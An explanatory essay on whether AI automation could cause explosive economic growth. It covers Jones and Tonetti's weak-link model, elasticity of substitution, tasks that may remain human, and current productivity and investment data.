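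Hanson ended by saying that anyone who expected a faster change should explain, in standard economic terms, why some technology would meet these conditions. One candidate, from his later work on machine intelligence, is a machine that can do any job for less than a worker's wage. It would improve nearly every project that employs people, including the worst. If consumption per person grew by 45 per cent a year, about as fast as output grows in that later model, the worst project would have to return 48 per cent under the 1998 equations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports Sandberg's similar conclusion that extremely rapid growth would probably follow if some form of mental capital became cheap to copy.

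The later model gets this result partly by weakening the bottlenecks that worried Hanson in 1998. It gives every input a fixed weight (σ = 1), so reserving some jobs for people slows growth only moderately. If those jobs were complements to everything else, their weight would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would slow down. Machine intelligence therefore meets Hanson's requirement of a broadly useful technology only if it can do nearly all essential work.

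### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much tasks of this kind, which they call weak links, have held back growth. Nobody had data on which tasks machines had taken over and when, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

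The calibration sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower because those studies include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Automation then contributes 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 per cent a year, by the formula for the ceiling. The effective productivity of labour actually grew by 2.3 per cent a year, so automation accounts for all of that growth and leaves none to attribute to people getting better at their tasks.

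A company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster at their tasks than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, American business would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity.

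These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines had taken over tasks at half the pace it reported, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and automation might explain very little of past growth. The March 2026 draft also warns that its numbers may change. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the economists' February talk, attributed around half of past growth to automation.

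To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation. If past trends continue, growth speeds up so slowly that income per person is 3 per cent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 per cent above it in 2060. An earlier abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution posted in February 2026 under the paper's title, gave 4 and 19 per cent. Jones's slides from May give 4 and 15 per cent.

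In the other case, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual growth has not yet risen this way, so the economy is not on that path, though it could join it later.

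The line between the two cases is thin. The model explodes if a measure of its feedback exceeds 1, where the measure is roughly

(0.5 + x/0.7) / 3

with x in per cent a year. The 0.5 stands for people's own improvement and the 3 for the economy's present growth rate. With x at 1.7 the result is just below 1, and with x at 1.75 it equals 1. An error in ChatGPT's estimates far smaller than the one Jones and Tonetti test for would therefore change the ultimate outcome. It would hardly change the next few decades, because close to the threshold the economy takes generations to speed up.

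Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that automation will come earlier than Jones will consider, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The fastest case in Jones's newer projections has 13 per cent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Neither of the two cases has machines becoming able to do all remaining work within a few years. They show how slow growth would be if automation stayed gradual, but the two sides disagree about whether it will.

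### How fast the remaining tasks must disappear

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". The model of Aghion and colleagues gives a simple measure of how fast that is. For output to keep growing at a rate g with a constant workforce, the ceiling has to rise at least as fast, so

x ≥ (1 − σ)·g

The percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year must be at least (1 − σ) times the growth rate. If people become better at the tasks they keep, the requirement is slightly lower.

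With σ at 0.3, every doubling of output requires the share of tasks that people do to fall by 38 per cent. That share has historically fallen by 1.7 per cent a year, a pace at which a 38 per cent fall takes about 29 years. An economy that doubled every year would need a fall that large every year. After ten such doublings, the share would have dropped from 19 per cent to 0.15 per cent.

Output grows exponentially if x is constant, and faster than exponentially only if x keeps rising. It can become infinite at a definite date only if people's share of essential tasks reaches zero by then.

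One reason to expect x to rise is that automating the remaining tasks would be lucrative. In the example of the house, construction ends up with 99.9 per cent of the spending, so anyone who can automate it stands to gain almost the whole market. Digital researchers would therefore work on automating such tasks. But the tasks people still do are the ones that have resisted automation longest, and each further step may be harder than the last.

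If people must always do some essential task, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that task. But output can rise a great deal before then. The table is based on Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, assuming that machines can do unlimited amounts of every other task and that displaced workers move to the tasks that still need people.

| Share of tasks that always need people | Largest rise in output per worker if σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.5 |
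|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 times | 6 times |
| 5 per cent | 9 times | 25 times |
| 3 per cent | 18 times | 69 times |
| 1 per cent | 85 times | 620 times |

A single permanent weak link, meaning an essential task that machines never do, is enough to keep output finite. But output could still expand greatly unless people keep several per cent of all essential tasks.

### What might stay with people

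Physical work is the most common candidate for work that machines will not do. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Such work has been harder to automate than chess or algebra, a pattern that economists call Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out when this difficulty would preserve human jobs. A high cost of automation is enough if computing stays limited, but if computing grows without limit, at least one essential physical task must be infinitely expensive to automate.

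It is hard to defend the assumption that a machine could do a task only at infinite cost when a human body can do it on the energy from a few meals a day. A long delay is much easier to believe. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates. His lecture slides give driverless cars as an example of how long one link can take: an American defence agency held a race for them in 2005, more than twenty years ago. Jones also recalls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, and notes that there are now more radiologists, at higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job.

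Some work is valuable because a person does it. Few people would pay to watch robots play professional football, and many parents will want a human teacher for a five-year-old. Such work could remain a weak link in total output for ever, but chip factories can be built without it. If people spent most of their growing incomes on these services, measured growth in total output would slow, while machines could go on multiplying and improving chips at full speed. The objection is therefore much stronger against explosive growth in GDP than against explosive growth in computing.

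Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow the use of AI even after the technical conditions for acceleration are met. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification as the last weak link, and argues that if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent of essential oversight would still hold back the singularity. By the calculation above, output per worker could rise 85-fold before that 1 per cent halted further growth.

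Oversight might limit growth sooner than this suggests, because decisions also take time. If a new factory needs a permit that takes a year, no number of machines can build it in a month. But people choose these limits and can relax them. A government that wanted faster growth, or feared a rival's growth, could let machines check other machines, so the limit would last only as long as enough countries agreed to keep it.

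### What economic statistics show so far

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of runaway growth in ordinary economic data. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in economics, proposed six:

- capital becomes a good substitute for labour, with σ above 1
- productivity growth rises
- capital's share of income rises
- the amount of capital per unit of output rises, perhaps at an increasing pace
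- information technology makes up a growing share of capital
- productivity grows in ways that the official accounts miss

He concluded that the singularity was not near. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that, by his tests, growth of 20 per cent a year was a century or more away.

*Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) now updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the six signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because full automation would let each machine produce more, which could lower the ratio. On 1 July 2026, six of its twelve indicators were neutral, including growth in output and productivity. Four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence.

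The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets, have both been rising for many years. The researchers compare recent values with 2010 levels, so an old trend that merely continues can count as strong evidence. They see no decisive sign of a transformation.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost twice the 1.4 per cent average of the past decade. He thinks companies are beginning to benefit from earlier investment in AI, but wants several more periods of growth to confirm it. The Washington think tank CSIS is more doubtful. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, it points out that output growth rose to about 5 per cent a year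 in the boom of the late 1990s, whereas after the financial crisis productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell. CSIS thinks the recent rise looks more like the second case.

A large effect on productivity would have been surprising, because so little of the working day involved AI. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, puts generative AI's share of American working hours at 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If it raised output by a quarter during those hours, total productivity would be only about 1.4 per cent higher. Use has grown since then, but this is roughly the size of effect that economists are trying to detect amid recessions, data revisions and changes in hiring.

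Forecasts for the next decade are also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who calculate 0.7 points.

Investors seem to expect more. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. They ask how much productivity would have to rise for this spending to pay off. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the AI sector grows from about 3 per cent of GDP to 8 per cent by 2030 even outside the paper's most dramatic scenarios. But these figures reflect what companies hope to earn, and the companies could be wrong.

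A small effect in 2026 is weak evidence of what full automation would do, partly because companies that adopt a new general technology first spend years reorganising and retraining. Official statistics miss much of that investment. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues call the resulting path a productivity J-curve, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists among the main ideas in this field.

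Design and construction are complementary tasks, so if software improved design a thousandfold, the output of houses would only double. If machines later improved construction a thousandfold too, output would reach a thousand times its original level, and no one could have predicted this from the statistics of the first stage. Jones and Tonetti find the same problem in their projection from historical trends. Their simulations are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, whether machines eventually do everything and growth explodes or people keep 3 per cent of the tasks and growth fades.
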